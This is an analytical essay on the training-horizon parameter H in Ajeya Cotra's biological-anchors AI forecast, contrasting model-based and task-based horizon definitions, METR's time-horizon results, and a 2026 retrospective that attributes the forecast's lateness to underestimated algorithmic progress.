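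Reasoning training has lengthened the feedback interval for some data points by a factor of 10,000 and the average by perhaps a factor of two. Developers need few of these long data points because the model has already learned most of what it needs from text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Cotra's formula puts the requirement at about 1.1 trillion data points. If each of the 6,400 updates in the commenter's example used 10,000 chains, the developer would need only 64 million chains, about one for every 17,000 data points in the formula.

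This average describes only current training runs. Cotra found it harder to judge what mixture a transformative model would need. She considered the human genome as a hint. It holds only about 750 megabytes, and evolution tested genomes over whole lifetimes, so there might be relatively little to learn over horizons of years. When she treated the genome's 7.5e8 bytes as the parameters that need long-horizon training, she got a median of 3e33 FLOP, far below the 1e38 of her long class.

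Cotra was sceptical of this genome-based estimate because it implied that people should already have succeeded at an easier problem, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed that a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could do this. Mice have genomes about the same size as humans do, so the genome-based estimate implied that training the model would have cost only a few million dollars, compared with $200 million by her main formula. At the lower price, she would have expected to see better results by 2020.

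The *Beyond The Last Horizon* post offers another rough mixture for current models: perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If these are shares of data points, and the tasks take 1, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens respectively, the average length is about 190 tokens, or a minute at reading speed. If they are shares of tokens, the average is just over 1 token. Statements about what fraction of training is long-horizon are therefore of little use unless we know whether they refer to data points or tokens.

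### The horizon of GPT-3

A more basic disagreement, which the definition of H doesn't resolve, is whether a horizon belongs to a model or to a task. Two forecasters who discussed Cotra's draft online disagreed about GPT-3's horizon. One argued that it was very short, because H is the number of subjective seconds per training data point and GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token. GPT-3 had still learned a surprising amount, which suggested that short horizons might be enough for a transformative model.

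The other forecaster thought it was a mistake to give GPT-3 a horizon, because a horizon is a property of a task and GPT-3 could perform any task that fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens. On that view, its 300 billion training tokens amount to about 150 million examples of that length. A summariser and a personal assistant should have different forecasts even if both start from the same pretraining, and H is the only term in Cotra's formula that can make those forecasts differ.

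At reading speed, GPT-3's horizon is a third of a second on the model-based definition and up to 11 minutes on the task-based one. Cotra's text gives some support to both definitions. Her formula counts subjective seconds per data point, but in a footnote she refers to GPT-3's horizon "on downstream tasks" and judges it short because most of those tasks would take a person less than a minute. The forecaster who favoured the task-based definition suggested that the ambiguity arose because Cotra had assumed developers would train a model directly for one transformative task. The two definitions agree in that case, but differ when most of the training is general pretraining.

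Estimating the cost of a training run requires the model-based definition of H, because the developer pays for the tokens that pass through the model. Under this definition, if a developer can turn a pretrained model into an assistant with a small amount of extra training, H stays short, and the task's greater difficulty has to be counted as more parameters or more data points. Cotra's formula has no separate term for difficulty.

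Both forecasters accepted that a model might learn mostly from next-token prediction and then need only a little compute for additional training on a long task. Developers now build reasoning models in a similar way, although reinforcement learning has come to use much more compute than the negligible amount the forecasters had in mind.

### Training horizons and METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon raises the same problem in a newer form, because it is also a length of time and concerns long tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls Cotra's draft the earliest discussion of horizons it knows of and uses it to explain METR's results. People usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, whereas a model's score levels off. The group attributes this to training models mostly on short tasks. A developer can easily give a model a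 billion next-token predictions, but a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours of play. People have had some practice at long projects, benefit from evolution's much longer training and need fewer examples.

On this account, a short training horizon causes a short METR horizon. But the group notes that the two definitions differ and that its own comes more directly from the researcher Richard Ngo's work. H depends on the feedback in training, while METR's horizon depends on the finished model and the set of test tasks.

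In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Anthropic hasn't published the model's training mix, but if reinforcement learning used no more than ten times as many tokens as pretraining, the average training horizon was at most 11 tokens, or a few seconds at reading speed. The METR horizon would then be more than 5,000 times as long as the training horizon. This suggests that, at least for software, short-horizon training carries over to long tasks much better than the AI Futures Project's explanation implies on its own.

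Software may be unusually favourable, though. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. One model, with one training history, can therefore have a METR horizon of hours in one domain and minutes in another, so METR's chart doesn't give a value for H. Putting 4 hours 49 minutes into Cotra's formula, with her central values for the other terms, would give a meaningless figure of about 1e35 FLOP.

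We can't infer H from a plot of METR's horizon against training compute either. In *10x more training compute*, ten times the compute goes with a horizon about five times as long. Using only four GPT models, the factor is 3.2. If METR's horizon were H, and developers kept the model size and the number of data points fixed, ten times the compute would make the horizon ten times as long. But developers changed all of these together while improving their methods, and in this data METR's horizon correlates more closely with a model's release date than with its compute. One commenter noticed that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained to reason, lie above the line. That fits the idea that reasoning training extends METR's horizon with little compute, though two models are too few to establish it.

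Forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend don't need to estimate H, but they must decide what METR horizon is long enough. METR chose one month, or 167 working hours. One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project gave six weeks as the average for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Eli, a forecaster in the group, gave a range extending to 1,200 years because he doubted that success on METR's tasks translates into success on real projects of the same length. METR warns that long horizons are hard to interpret. Its tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people, and it's unclear from its tests how much guidance a manager should give an AI with a three-year horizon.

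The shape of the trend also adds uncertainty. If an AI eventually learns to plan, organise and acquire skills well enough to split up any project, its METR horizon could grow faster and faster while its training horizon stays the same. According to METR, changing one parameter for this acceleration can move the arrival of the first automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050.

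### What the 2026 retrospective blames

The retrospective in Astral Codex Ten attributes the lateness of Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. It doesn't attribute the error to H. Cotra relied mainly on a finding that the computation needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months, then chose a slower rate for transformative AI, an improvement of about 30% per year. Epoch AI's later data put the improvement at about 200% per year.

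According to the retrospective, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute (actual computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of almost 700. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the estimated arrival of artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

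The retrospective gives two reasons for thinking that horizons mattered little. First, Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, so using only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Second, her estimates span about twelve orders of magnitude, so the differences between horizons look small by comparison. The retrospective also treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as too minor to explain the error, because those models affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring.

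Cotra's weighted average may well have been insensitive to H, but her estimates for individual horizons were not. Her medians for the short and long classes are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes almost 13 years to close at 3.6-fold growth per year and about 7 at 10.7-fold. When the forecaster who preferred the task-based definition put all the weight on short horizons in a slightly modified version of Cotra's model, the median moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. With faster growth, an error in H shifts the forecast by fewer years, which is a better reason to care less about it now than the insensitivity of the average.

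The retrospective also wrongly tests Cotra's horizons against the length of tasks. It rules out her short class because METR has shown that AIs can already do tasks that take people seconds, and it considers a horizon of years unlikely because most projects don't take years or can be divided into shorter ones. But Cotra's short class is a claim about training. It says that a model trained with feedback every few seconds could become transformative after about 1e31 FLOP. All the GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 would need more than seven years to do that much computation, so nobody has tried it.

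It is also hard to separate H cleanly from algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to grade individual steps and reaches the same performance with a tenth of the reinforcement learning. In Cotra's formula, this is a fall in H, but someone comparing the computation needed for a given result would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Some of the algorithmic progress that Cotra underestimated could therefore be the shortening of horizons she expected in the 2030s, happening early. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.
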